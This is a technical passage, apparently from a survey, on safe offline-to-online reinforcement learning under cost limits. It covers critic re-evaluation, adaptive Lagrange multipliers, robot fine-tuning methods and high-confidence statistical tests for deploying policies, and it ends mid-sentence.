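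The logarithms form an entropy term, which raises both predictions where π₀ is uncertain. The higher reward encourages exploration, and the higher cost adds some caution. Chen and colleagues set α to 0.001 because λ is small at first and reward drives the early updates. They set α_c to only 0.0005 to keep the cost estimate accurate. If −log π₀ averages 3 and γ = 0.99, the term adds about 0.3 to the predicted reward and 0.15 to the predicted cost. But with continuous actions, π₀ is a probability density, and −log π₀ is negative wherever the density exceeds 1. An average of −3 would lower the predicted cost by 0.15, so the term is not a dependable safety margin.

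Chen and colleagues prove that after K rounds of regression the critic's error is at most

√(Cε) / (1 − γ) + γᴷ × (initial error).

With γ = 0.99, about 460 rounds reduce the inherited error by a factor of 100. The first part remains and depends on the regression error ε and on C, the largest ratio of how often π₀ produces a state and action to how often the behaviour policy does. Like Le and colleagues' guarantee, this one requires data that cover the policy's actions.

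The re-evaluation improved the rank correlations most for recorded states and actions:

| Critic and test data | BallCircle, before → after | CarRun, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reward, recorded pairs | −0.39 → 0.83 | −0.51 → 0.83 |
| Reward, random pairs | −0.24 → 0.57 | −0.11 → −0.01 |
| Cost, recorded pairs | 0.17 → 0.83 | −0.43 → 0.49 |
| Cost, random pairs | −0.25 → 0.36 | −0.24 → 0.13 |

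In CarRun the critics still ranked random pairs little better than chance. Rank correlation also ignores the level of the predictions, so a critic that always predicts half the true cost can still have a correlation of 1. Marvel limits the harm from such errors by setting λ from measured episode costs. Chen and colleagues found that the re-evaluated critics tended to be too optimistic about unfamiliar actions. They welcome this optimism because it makes the agent explore, but it also makes early violations more likely.

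### Why the offline multiplier does not fit

With BEAR-Lagrangian, another offline method, λ ended at about 1,500 in BallCircle, whereas online training with SAC-Lagrangian needed about 0.65. Chen and colleagues' step size for λ was 0.0001, so even if the agent incurred no cost, λ would fall by only 0.002 per update and take about 750,000 updates to come down from 1,500. If λ instead starts from zero and the cost is 80, it rises by 0.006 per update and takes more than 100 updates to reach 0.65, during which the policy trains with too weak a penalty. CPQ has no multiplier to pass on.

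Chen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict the right starting value, so Marvel uses a PID controller that can correct a poor one quickly. Its gains change during training:

K_P ← K_P [1 + 0.05 (C̄ − d) / C̄],
K_I ← K_I [1 + 0.05 (C̄ − d) / C̄],
K_D ← K_D [1 + 0.05 σ / C̄].

C̄ is the average of recent smoothed episode costs, and σ is their standard deviation. Each gain must stay between 0.1 and 10 times its initial value. If the limit is 20 and C̄ stays at 80, K_P and K_I grow by 3.75% per update and reach the maximum after about 63 updates. If C̄ is 16, they shrink by 1.25% per update, which makes the controller gentler near the limit.

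The formula changes the gains much more when costs are very low. At C̄ = 1, it cuts K_P and K_I by 95%, so a gain at its initial value drops to the minimum in one update. The controller is weakest after a period of such low costs, and if the cost jumps back to 80, the gains need another 63 updates to return to their initial values. K_D can only rise, and Chen and colleagues suggest studying ways to reset it when conditions change.

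Marvel collects three episodes for each policy update, so its controller has new cost measurements at every update. A growing-batch learner gets none between deployments. The critic re-evaluation transfers more easily, because a growing-batch learner could repeat it before every round, holding the deployed policy fixed and training on the whole accumulated dataset.

### How well Marvel worked

Chen and colleagues ran ten simulated tasks with five random seeds each and a cost limit of 20. In BallCircle, 100 policy updates used 300 episodes, or 60,000 environment steps. The comparison methods included SO2, which fine-tunes the offline policy, updating the critic more often and adding noise to target actions, and PEX, which chooses between actions proposed by an old and a new policy based on the actions' predicted values.

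| BallCircle, reward / cost | After 100 updates | After 500 updates |
|---|---|---|
| Marvel | 580.3 / 19.2 | 603.9 / 19.8 |
| Direct fine-tuning | 54.7 / 0.0 | 176.6 / 18.5 |
| Training from scratch | 170.8 / 88.9 | 241.7 / 10.9 |
| SO2 | 54.4 / 0.0 | 58.4 / 2.0 |
| PEX | 0.0 / 119.7 | −4.3 / 39.9 |

The paper's main text says all the comparison methods used the adaptive controller, but its appendix says direct fine-tuning did not. The discrepancy probably matters little, because in a separate test the adaptive controller without re-evaluated critics did about as badly as direct fine-tuning.

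Chen and colleagues also tested the parts of the re-evaluation separately in BallCircle. Without the entropy term, the final reward fell from 603.9 to 511.3. When they also re-evaluated only the reward critic, the reward fell to 364.7. Re-evaluating only the cost critic gave a reward of 64.1. All these versions stayed within the cost limit. Training new critics from random weights on the old data failed, with a reward of 1.2 and a cost of 51.0.

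The choice of controller also affected the cost. With the ordinary λ update, the cost took much longer to fall. With fixed PID gains, the cost averaged close to the limit but often went far above it.

Marvel's cost can still spike early in fine-tuning, and results after 100 updates can miss a spike that has already passed. In CarRun, a spike was visible at that point. Marvel started from a BEAR-Lagrangian policy with a cost of 17.0, which was within the limit, but the cost was 60.0 after 100 updates and 19.2 after 500. A user who cares about training cost would have done better to leave that policy unchanged for the first 300 episodes. By contrast, Marvel cut the cost of the CPQ policy for the same task from 72.0 to 17.0 with almost no loss of reward.

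Some comparison methods did better than Marvel on particular tasks. In BallRun, SO2 had a higher reward after 100 updates (338.6 against 276.0), and training from scratch had a slightly higher one after 500 (315.2 against 306.6), all within the cost limit. In AntCircle, PEX ended with a higher reward than Marvel (6.9 against 5.6), but both are tiny. CDT, a fine-tuned sequence model, reached 161.2 on the same task, but its cost of 36.4 exceeded the limit. In AntRun, Marvel hardly improved on its starting policy.

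Trained only on the offline data, CDT reached 521.7 in BallCircle and 328.7 in CarCircle within the limit, compared with 603.9 and 341.3 for Marvel after fine-tuning. Part of Marvel's large gain therefore came from starting with a weak offline policy, and a better offline method might have achieved much of that gain without any new collisions.

### Whether to keep the critics

Marvel's failure with new critics conflicts with the results of *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). This method pretrains only a policy, which learns to imitate the data. It then creates a new critic and warms it up on the same data for about 0.5% of the total training steps before the policy acts. Across eight groups of robot manipulation tasks, this usually matched or beat fine-tuning with a pretrained critic. On one group of puzzles,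 the success rate was about 0.7, compared with less than 0.4 with a pretrained critic.

These tasks had no cost limit. A poor reward critic wastes time, but a new cost critic may predict almost no cost anywhere, which makes every action look safe. Training time may also explain some of the conflict, because Chen and colleagues limited the number of re-evaluation steps. Marvel's result is more relevant to safe learning, and it favours re-evaluating the old critics over discarding them.

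Li and colleagues describe two compromises. WSRL collects some data with the pretrained policy to calibrate the pretrained critic before fine-tuning. OPT trains a second critic on old and new data and gradually changes the weight given to each critic. If people supply the cost labels, the cost function may also need adjusting after offline training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns one from offline data, then adjusts it during policy training with labels for small batches of new episodes.

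### A policy network that has trained too long

A policy can perform well offline and still be a poor starting point for online learning. In *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Qing and colleagues (2026) trained policies on a maze task for between 250,000 and 2 million offline steps, with 20 random seeds. The policies had similar scores at the end of offline training, but those trained longer offline improved less online, and those trained for 1 or 2 million steps hardly improved. Longer offline training also left fewer units active in the policy network, a common sign of lost plasticity.

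The proposed remedy, REFIT, trains a new network to imitate the old policy's actions. It freezes a random share of the new network's units during imitation and unfreezes them before online learning. The critics carry over unchanged. Across 16 tasks, REFIT raised the total score by 35% with one base algorithm and 20% with another.

These tasks had no cost limit either. A copied policy may differ slightly from the original, and even a small difference can cause a collision near an obstacle. An engineer who uses REFIT under a cost limit should therefore evaluate the copy's cost separately.

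### What to do with the old data

Adding the old dataset directly to the online replay buffer can also cause trouble. When Chen and colleagues tried this with SAC-Lagrangian, the cost went far above the limit. Marvel uses the old data only to re-evaluate the critics and starts online learning with an empty buffer. Because the new buffer contains no old accidents, their influence on the cost critic can gradually fade. A compromise is to sample fixed shares of old and new data.

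The mix of safe and unsafe episodes in the dataset also matters. Cao, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *FOSP*, varied this mix in a navigation task. Policies trained on mostly safe data often violated the constraints, while those trained on mostly unsafe data were too cautious. They attribute both results to the learned environment model predicting costs poorly when the data were unbalanced. Filtering out every accident before pretraining can therefore make the first online policy more dangerous.

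### Keeping the offline policy as a guide

FOSP freezes the offline policy and trains a second one alongside it. Both policies propose an action at each step, and FOSP is more likely to choose the one with the better balance of predicted reward and cost. It also carries over the critics and the model of the environment from offline training.

Cao and colleagues tested FOSP on a real robot arm that had to reach targets without hitting obstacles of unfamiliar shapes and sizes. Across three tasks with 20 trials each, the arm violated the safety constraint in 50–60% of trials before fine-tuning and 20–30% afterwards, while its success rate rose from 20–40% to 50–65%. During fine-tuning, it still violated the constraint in 40–45% of trials.

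*RBGA* (Yu, Zhou et al., 2026) also keeps the offline policy fixed as a guide, but chooses between it and the new policy based on the cost budget left in the episode. Suppose the limit is 30 and the episode has already accumulated a cost of 22, leaving 8. A cost critic predicts a further cost of 7 if the guide acts now and 6.5 if the new policy does. The guide acts because its predicted cost is within the remaining budget and no more than 1 above the new policy's. If the new policy's predicted cost were 5, the new policy would act. If both predictions were above 8, the action with the lower predicted cost would be chosen. The guide's role shrinks over the first 40% of training and then ends.

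In four simulated tasks with two robotic hands, RBGA kept the cost near the limit and earned more reward than six other methods. Without the budget rule, it took longer to meet the limit and earned no more reward. The theoretical guarantee is loose. Even with a perfect cost critic, it allows the guide to add 37.5 to the average violation in 75-step episodes, which is more than the limit of 30.

The "online" phase also took place in simulation, with 512 parallel environments and about 41 million steps. Yu and colleagues then showed the trained policy grasping a cube with a real hand, but did not train on the hardware. Their results support the budget rule more than safe learning on a physical robot. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) also uses an existing policy for safe exploration.

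### Failure-aware learning on a real robot

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, did train on hardware. Their method, FARL, aims to prevent failures that require a person to step in, such as a broken object or a ball that rolls out of reach. Before online learning it needs three kinds of demonstration:

- Successful attempts train the task policy.
- Escapes from near-failures train a recovery policy.
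- Failures, together with the successful attempts, train a world model, which predicts what will happen over the next few steps.

Online, the task policy proposes an action and the world model simulates its consequences. FARL adds up the predicted violations, with less weight on later ones. If the total is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. For example, if each step has 0.9 times the weight of the one before and the predicted violations are 0, 0 and 0.5, the total is 0.9² × 0.5 ≈ 0.41, which would trigger recovery at a threshold of 0.3. The task policy continues to learn, but the world model and the recovery policy stay fixed because failure data are too scarce to update the recovery policy reliably.

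FARL was tested on a Franka robot arm in three tasks: pushing a fragile object around a wall, pushing an object past a moving obstacle, and kicking a ball on uneven turf. Over 50 training episodes per task, it had 73.1% fewer failures on average than Uni-O4, the same learning method without the safety components. Collecting the demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes per task.

Li and colleagues also report that performance rose by 11.3%, which matches FARL's average gain over its own starting returns. Uni-O4 gained about 15% by the same measure, from lower starting returns. FARL's final returns were higher than Uni-O4's in two tasks and slightly lower in the fragile-object task, but all three differences were smaller than the variation in returns. The hardware results are therefore strong evidence that FARL reduces failures, but only weak evidence that it learns better.

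In simulation, FARL reduced episodes with a failure by an average of 43.6% over a million training steps. Between 879 and 3,393 such episodes remained per task, which is far too many for a robot that handles glass. These counts exclude the failures needed to train the world model, which used 20,000 to 200,000 recorded transitions in the simulated tasks.

Both safety components reduced failures in the simulated ball task. The number of failure episodes rose from 879 to 1,687 when an ordinary safety critic replaced the world model, and to 2,023 when a planner that searched for safe actions replaced the recovery policy. Three standard safe learning methods did badly when they started from the same offline policy. In one pushing task, their final returns were between 95 and 421, compared with 4,594 for FARL.

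### Checks before the first online update

The cheapest checks need only stored data, so it makes sense to do them before the robot moves:

1. Confirm that the old data and the online system define cost in the same way. Yu and colleagues replaced their benchmark's yes-or-no cost with a continuous one, and a critic trained on one version would give wrong predictions for the other.
2. Count the costly transitions and look at where they occur. If there are almost none, collect or simulate failures before trusting a cost critic.
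3. Choose the starting policy. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranks several candidates by off-policy evaluation, then switches between them during fine-tuning as online results arrive. If two versions of a policy score equally well, the one with less offline training may adapt better.
4. Hold the policy fixed and re-evaluate both critics without the offline penalties. Compare their predictions with real costs in episodes left out of training, and check the level as well as the ranking.
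5. Test the fallback controller and the stopping rule.
6. Run the unchanged policy and measure its cost. If it is over the limit, as the CPQ policy in CarRun was, reduce the cost before trying to improve the reward.
7. Train the critics on the new transitions while the policy stays fixed.
8. Choose a starting value for λ by making trial updates to copies of the policy. If the measured cost is already close to the limit, a suitable λ leaves the predicted cost roughly unchanged. A value that sharply raises the predicted cost is too low, and one that drives it to zero is too high.

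## Testing a candidate policy before deployment

The test before deployment checks whether a candidate policy's cost is likely to stay below d. The cost critic from training is unreliable for this test, because training pushes the policy towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates. The test needs recorded episodes not used in training and a method for off-policy evaluation, which means estimating a policy's cost from episodes collected by other policies.

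### Estimating cost from other policies' episodes

Importance sampling reweights whole episodes. If policy π_b collected an episode and π′ is the candidate, the episode gets the weight

w = Πₜ π′(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ),

and the estimated cost of π′ is the average of w × C, where C is the total cost of an episode. An episode that the candidate would produce twice as often counts twice. The estimate is unbiased as long as π_b sometimes takes every action that π′ takes. It also works with plain undiscounted costs, so nobody has to convert the limit.

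The main weakness of importance sampling is its variance, which can grow exponentially with the length of the episode. Suppose π_b picks between two actions at random and the candidate picks one of them 60% of the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.2 or 0.8. If episodes last 100 steps, 1,000 recorded episodes are only about as informative as 20 from the candidate, and if they last 1,000 steps, the recorded episodes provide almost no information. Dividing the weighted sum of returns by the sum of the weights, instead of by the number of episodes, reduces the variance but adds some bias.

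Fitted Q evaluation, the series of regressions that Le and colleagues proposed, avoids the long product of ratios. For a fixed candidate, it computes

Q_k = argmin_f Σᵢ [f(sᵢ, aᵢ) − cᵢ − γ Q_{k−1}(s′ᵢ, π′(s′ᵢ))]²,

and averages the final critic's predictions over the starting states. Its main weakness is bias, which more data may not remove. In Le and colleagues' error bound, with γ = 0.99 and data that cover the candidate perfectly, the network's worst error in representing a regression target still counts about 2,000 times. An error of 0.01 could therefore shift the estimated cost by 20.

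Fitted Q evaluation did much better in practice than this bound suggests. Le and colleagues used it to estimate one policy's constraint cost in each of two tasks, with 10% to 100% of the data and 30 random draws. In the grid world, it was about as accurate as doubly robust estimators, which combine importance weights with a learned prediction. In the car-racing game, it was far more accurate than the alternatives.

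Fitted Q evaluation also assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant to the future. *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, 2025) applies two tests of this assumption to hourly records from six people with diabetes. Both tests rejected it when the state covered one, two or three hours of history, but not when it covered four. An estimate based on only the latest hour could therefore be wrong no matter how much data was used. Importance sampling does not need this assumption if the policies choose their actions from the recorded observations.

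A third approach is to simulate the candidate in a learned model of the environment. With M simulated episodes, the estimate is

Ĵ_c(π′) = (1/M) Σⱼ Σₜ ĉ(sₜʲ, aₜʲ),

where ĉ is the predicted cost of step t in episode j. The model's errors at one step carry over into the next, and simulating more episodes only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *PERRY*, correct for this by adding the average gap between real and simulated returns. If simulated episodes cost 12 on average and comparable real ones cost 3 more, the corrected estimate is 15. Their confidence intervals covered the true values in tests on inventory control, robotics and medical treatment. But the real episodes have to be reweighted to match the candidate, so the variance of importance sampling partly returns.

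A sensible approach is to choose a candidate using fitted Q evaluation or simulation, then use importance sampling for the final test, where a provable error rate matters more than a precise estimate.

### The high-confidence test

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned such estimates into a rule for deployment. They required a lower bound on a policy's return to exceed a floor. Applied to cost, the procedure is:

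1. Split the recorded episodes into a training set and a test set. Thomas and colleagues put one fifth in the training set and the rest in the test set.
2. Train a single candidate on the training set, favouring policies that look likely to pass.
3. From the test set, compute an upper bound that falls below the candidate's true cost with probability at most δ.
4. Deploy the candidate if the bound is below d. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and keep the old policy.

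The simplest bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent episodes whose cost lies between 0 and B, it is

upper bound = average cost + B √(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Suppose episode costs range from 0 to 100, the limit is 20, and 1,000 episodes from the candidate itself have an average cost of 15. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 3.9, so the upper bound is 18.9 and the candidate passes.

Before deployment, however, the episodes come from other policies. If the importance weights go up to 10, a weighted cost can reach 1,000, and the margin grows from 3.9 to 39. This raises the bound to about 54, so the candidate fails even though its estimated cost is the same. Passing would take about 60,000 episodes from other policies, compared with 600 from the candidate itself.

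Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the costs, while a t-test also uses their measured spread. If the costs of the candidate's own 1,000 episodes have a standard deviation of 20, the t-test gives an upper bound of 16.0. But it assumes that the average is normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when a few episodes have enormous weights.

For cost, that assumption can fail in a way that makes an unsafe candidate look safe. Suppose each recorded episode has a one in 1,000 chance of taking a shortcut that ends in a crash with a cost of 100, and all other episodes have zero cost. The candidate would take the shortcut a quarter of the time, so its true average cost is 25. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 recorded episodes contain no shortcut. The estimated cost and the measured spread are then both zero, and the candidate passes the t-test.

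The remedy is to weight 100 − C instead of C, compute a lower bound on its average, and subtract that bound from 100. Statisticians call this mirroring. The recorded episodes without a shortcut have a weight of about 0.75, so the average of w × (100 − C) is about 75. The estimated cost is therefore about 25, and the candidate correctly fails the test. Mirroring in effect assigns the maximum cost to any behavior of the candidate that is missing from the data. An average weight well below 1 is also a warning sign of missing behavior.

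### How the test performed

Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of computing the bound. The first was a concentration inequality they had introduced in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). Like Hoeffding's inequality, it makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It caps very large weighted returns, which keeps a lower bound valid while reducing its variance. The other two were the t-test and a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data 2,000 times. Both rely on approximations, so Thomas and colleagues call them "semi-safe".

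In simulations with a skewed distribution and an allowed error rate of 5%, the concentration inequality was so conservative that it made no errors in 100,000 trials. The bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% at every sample size. The t-test was too conservative with small samples, but its error rate approached 5% as the samples grew.

This caution determined how much data the method needed. In Mountain Car, a standard task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the method never changed the policy when it used the concentration inequality with 50 episodes, but it found improvements with 900. With 5,000 episodes, all three bounds led to an optimal policy.

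With little data, the search also tended to find candidates that looked excellent on the training set but failed the test. To counter this, Thomas and colleagues searched only among mixtures of the old policy and a new one, and used cross-validation to choose the new policy's share. This cut the 900 episodes to 400.

Daedalus, a method for repeated policy improvement, resembles growing-batch learning. It keeps a list of policies that have passed the test and collects a fixed number of episodes with the one that has the highest predicted performance. It adds a fifth of these episodes to the training set and the rest to the test set, then tests a new candidate. When it accepts a candidate, it empties the test set. A variant, Daedalus2, keeps the old test episodes.

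Daedalus2 was tested in a small grid world, in Mountain Car and in a digital marketing task built on data from a large company. With the bootstrap, it could certify improvements after as few as 50 episodes. Updating in rounds also worked better than updating once. After 200 episodes in Mountain Car, Daedalus2 reached a normalised return of 0.7 to 0.86 with the two approximate bounds, against about 0.6 for a single update on 200 episodes. Each accepted policy collected data closer to what even better policies would produce, so the next bound was tighter.

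Daedalus2 accepted no bad policies in the grid world or the marketing task, and accepted one less than 0.6% of the time in Mountain Car, well below the permitted 5%. But the marketing task had only ten runs, and ten runs without an error could still occur if the true error rate were a quarter. The test concerned return in all three tasks, so the experiments did not check a separate cost limit.

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) extended the test to other kinds of harm. It introduced the Seldonian framework, in which the user defines undesirable behaviour and the algorithm has to keep the probability of that behaviour below a chosen level. The 2015 method is the special case whose only constraint is that performance must not fall.

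*Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) applies the test to safety costs. Before releasing a policy, it computes an upper bound on these costs from episodes that the previously deployed policy collected. It uses a t-test, so the guarantee is approximate. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) combines the Seldonian approach with SPIBB's rule of copying the baseline where data are scarce. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) trains language models with the same sequence of splitting the data, choosing a candidate, testing it and possibly rejecting it.

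### Testing in every round

A 5% error rate applies to one test. If fifty unsafe candidates are tested independently, each with at most a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is up to 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

Thomas and colleagues stated that the error probability over k rounds of Daedalus was at most 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this bound to kδ, capped at 1. With fifty rounds and δ = 5%, the corrected bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. The erratum also leaves open whether the 92% formula holds for Daedalus, because Daedalus's tests share training data and so are not independent.

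The standard remedy is to divide the allowed error probability among the tests. With δ = 0.05/50 = 0.001, the margin in the Hoeffding example grows from 3.9 to 5.9. This raises the upper bound to 20.9, so the candidate that passed a single test now fails. The extra data needed are modest because δ appears only inside a logarithm. The candidate would pass with about 1,400 of its own episodes, compared with 600 for a single test.

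An operator who does not know how many rounds there will be can allot a smaller share of the budget δ to each successive round. *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026) allots δ/2^κ to round κ and uses fresh episodes each time, so the total over any number of rounds stays below δ. However, halving the share each round widens the margin, which reaches 13.7 for 1,000 episodes by round 50. Shares proportional to 1/κ² also have a finite sum, and they give a margin of 7.5 in round 50.

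Testing two candidates on the same data in one round and deploying whichever passes can also double the error rate. Thomas and colleagues therefore test only one, but *CSPI-MT* (2024) points out that with noisy data a single candidate often fails the test and the policy never changes. It instead tests several candidates, using bounds that hold for all of them at once.

*SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) selects and tests policies on the same data instead of splitting it. It adds noise to the selection so that no single record has much influence on which policies are chosen, then widens the bounds to account for the remaining influence. Each policy must protect a set of "guardrail" outcomes relative to a baseline. On real data about text-message notifications, the method found acceptable policies up to four times as often as the alternatives. It applies only when each person receives one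 decision that does not affect later cases, so it does not cover a robot whose action determines its next state.

### When the test data are no longer independent

Hoeffding's bound assumes that the test episodes had no influence on the candidate policy. Daedalus2 violates this assumption indirectly. The test episodes from round 1 help determine which policy collects the training data in round 2. Those data influence the next candidate, and the round 1 test episodes are then reused to test it. Thomas and colleagues accept this because they expect the effect to be small and the benefit of a larger test set to outweigh it.

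Their low error rates are encouraging, but a growing-batch learner can make the candidate depend much more strongly on the test data. If it trains its critics on the whole accumulated dataset, it has already used the test episodes to choose the candidate's actions. A low cost on those episodes may then reflect only chance outcomes that training exploited. The system should mark test episodes when it collects them and keep them out of training until the test is over. It has to set aside whole episodes, because transitions from the same episode resemble each other. After the test, it can add these episodes to the training data and collect new test episodes in the next round.

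Another dependence arises because each policy that collected the data was chosen using the results of earlier rounds. *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference* (2026) notes that the usual guarantees for importance sampling and doubly robust estimators require a behaviour policy that does not change in response to the data. It lists an adaptive doubly robust estimator and a method based on empirical likelihood as alternatives that allow such changes.

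Growing-batch learning allows a simpler solution because the deployed policy is fixed within each round. If the test uses only held-out episodes from the latest round, they are independent of each other and of the candidate, given everything that happened before that round. However, this makes the test set smaller. An operator who needs to pool several rounds has to use a method designed for adaptive data collection.

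### Bounds that allow continuous checking

Collecting more episodes after an inconclusive test and then testing again biases the result, even if the candidate never changes. Suppose each batch of episodes has an average cost of either 10 or 20 with equal probability, so the true cost is 15. An operator stops if the first batch averages 10, and otherwise collects a second batch and averages the two. The reported cost is then 10 half the time, 15 a quarter of the time and 20 a quarter of the time, so it averages 13.75 instead of 15.

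*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues, 2022) solves this with confidence sequences. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only at one sample size fixed in advance. With a confidence sequence, an operator can check the interval after every episode and deploy the candidate as soon as the upper bound drops below the limit. This is called "gated deployment".

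One construction uses imaginary bets. For each possible value m of the true average, a gambler starts with 1 and bets on each new observation Xᵢ. After t observations the gambler's wealth is

K_t(m) = Πᵢ [1 + λᵢ (Xᵢ − m)],

where λᵢ is the size of the bet, fixed before Xᵢ is known (it is unrelated to the Lagrange multiplier). If m is correct, the game is fair, and a gambler who cannot go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The method rules out m once the wealth reaches 20. For an upper bound on cost, Xᵢ is the mirrored quantity w × (1 − C/100).

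The collecting policy may change in response to earlier results, because each weight uses the probabilities of the policy that acted at the time. The method also works without knowing the largest possible weight. Waudby-Smith and colleagues give the example of a trial that assigns a new treatment to most patients with probability 1/5, but to a small high-risk group with probability 1/1,000. Most weights for the new treatment are then 5, but the largest is 1,000. A bound based on the largest weight would be very wide, whereas their bound depends on the variation in the data.

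*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) stresses that such bounds remain valid without a known maximum weight. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), which uses confidence sequences to study the inner workings of neural networks, explains that Hoeffding-style sequences widen in proportion to the largest weight, while betting sequences adapt to the measured variance.

*Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification* (Molitor, 2026) extends the method to several candidates. It gives each of m candidates an error budget of α/m and drops a candidate when its highest plausible value falls below another's lowest plausible value. Under a cost limit d, an operator could also drop any candidate whose lowest plausible cost is above d. The number of observations needed grows only logarithmically with m. It also grows with the inverse square of the gap between the best two policies, so halving that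 gap roughly quadruples the observations needed.

Continuous checking requires more data. If the candidate from the Hoeffding example has an average cost of 15 with a standard deviation of 20, it needs about 2,000 of its own episodes to pass under the closed-form bound that Molitor uses, compared with 600 for a single planned test. Betting-based confidence sequences are usually tighter than this closed-form bound.

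These methods were developed for contextual bandits, problems in which each case involves one decision. A robot's episode can be treated as one large decision, but its weight is still a product over every step, which increases the variance of the estimate. The system must also have recorded the probability of each action it took. If the old policy always took the same action in a given state, the data can't show the cost of a candidate that acts differently there. Each confidence sequence applies to a candidate fixed before its test data arrive, so a new candidate needs a new sequence and its own share of the error budget.

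All these tests also assume an unchanging environment, and Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are otherwise only approximate.

### When no candidate passes

A candidate often fails the test because the data are too weak to show whether it is safe. The gap between the estimate and the bound helps to distinguish this case from a candidate that is actually unsafe. Better evidence is needed when the estimate is 15 and the bound is 54, but a different candidate is needed when the estimate is 25 and the bound is 27.

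Collecting more episodes with the old policy reduces the margin, but only slowly if that policy rarely does what the candidate would do. Changing the old policy to take the candidate's preferred actions more often can be more effective, although it may have avoided those actions for good reason. In the Hoeffding example, the test needs about 60,000 episodes when the largest weight is 10, but about 5,400 would be enough if the change reduced that weight to 3.

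A smaller policy change makes the existing data more informative about the new policy. In the example with two actions, 1,000 episodes of 100 steps were only as informative as 20 episodes from a candidate that chose one action 60% of the time. A mixture that follows the candidate on a tenth of the steps and the old policy on the rest chooses that action 51% of the time, and the same 1,000 episodes are then as informative as about 960 from the mixture. The mixture gains only part of the improvement, but it collects data that make the next change easier to test.

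The new policy can also change only some decisions. In *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025), the learner may decline to decide in some cases, and the baseline policy acts instead. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method's safety test kept its error rate at or below 5%.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, calculate how large a step the data can justify. They limit how much more often the new policy may take an action than a known safe policy π₀ does:

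π_β(a | s) ∝ min(π′(a | s), β π₀(a | s)).

Suppose the safe policy takes three actions with probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the candidate with 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. With β = 2, the rule caps the third action at 0.1. After rescaling to sum to 1, the probabilities are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The method starts with a tiny β, which reproduces the safe policy, and raises it until the reweighted risk, including an allowance for one worst-case outcome, would exceed the limit. It stops at the first failure because, as Prinster and colleagues explain, estimating the risk at every β and picking the largest that looks safe would favour values whose risk the data happen to understate.

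In a simulated design task modelled on biological sequences, more than 80% of an unrestricted policy's proposals eventually broke the rules. The method held the violation rate near the chosen level. Moderate limits, which permitted violation rates above 60%, slightly improved the final designs because the policy wasted fewer trials, but few physical systems could accept so many violations. The guarantee covers only the average over possible datasets, so it is weaker than a 95% guarantee for each deployment. The experiments also used approximate weights, because the exact ones require too much computation.

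If the limit applies to average cost, an operator can deploy the candidate in a small share of episodes, as Safe DE-RL does with its exploratory policy. The candidate's cost is unknown, but the operator can calculate a safe share by assuming that each of its episodes has the highest possible cost. Suppose the old policy is known to cost 12 per episode, the limit is 20, and no episode can cost more than 100. Assigning the candidate 9% of the episodes would keep the expected average within the limit even if each of them cost 100 (0.91 × 12 + 0.09 × 100 ≈ 19.9).

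The candidate's own episodes all have a weight of 1, so a single planned test needs only 600 of them, or about 6,600 episodes in total. The candidate's share of episodes can also grow in stages. If its average cost is 15 at a check planned after 200 candidate episodes, Hoeffding's upper bound is 23.7, and the candidate could then take about two thirds of the episodes. The operator needs to either give each extra check its own part of the error budget or use a confidence sequence throughout.

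The system should assign episodes at random, because an operator who gives the candidate only easy cases will underestimate its cost. Giving the candidate a small share of episodes does not make any of those episodes safer. If its true cost is 60, each person or machine in the trial group faces three times the permitted average, even while the overall average stays within the limit.

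## Collecting the next batch within the cost limit

A safety test applies only to the policy that was tested. If the system then adds exploration to gather more informative data, it runs a different policy with a different cost. Suppose a candidate costs 18 per episode in testing, against a limit of 20, and random variation in its actions during data collection raises this to 26. The system then exceeds the limit during training even though the candidate passed its test. On-policy methods train the same policy that collects the data, so the test and training costs are equal. In methods that learn from replayed data, the two costs can differ, and an operator who measures only the test cost will not notice.

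### What a cautious agent never learns

Removing exploration is also a poor solution, because an agent learns little about actions it never tries. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* demonstrates this in a small grid world with two routes to a goal. A hidden guard stands on the short route in 10% or 15% of episodes. Passing that point costs 20 if the guard is there and 2 if not. The long route always costs 4 but earns less reward. The limit of 5 applies to the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, so only the long route stays within it.

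WCSAC, the tail-risk method, learned the long route in 60% of runs when the guard appeared 15% of the time, and in 30% of runs when it appeared 10% of the time. In the other runs it got stuck and took neither route. According to the paper, this happened because WCSAC overestimated the cost of the long route and explored too cautiously to correct the estimate.

The paper's own method, ORAC, raised these shares to 100% and 80%. It keeps WCSAC's updates and changes only the actions the agent takes while collecting data. At each step it shifts the policy's average action in the direction that most increases

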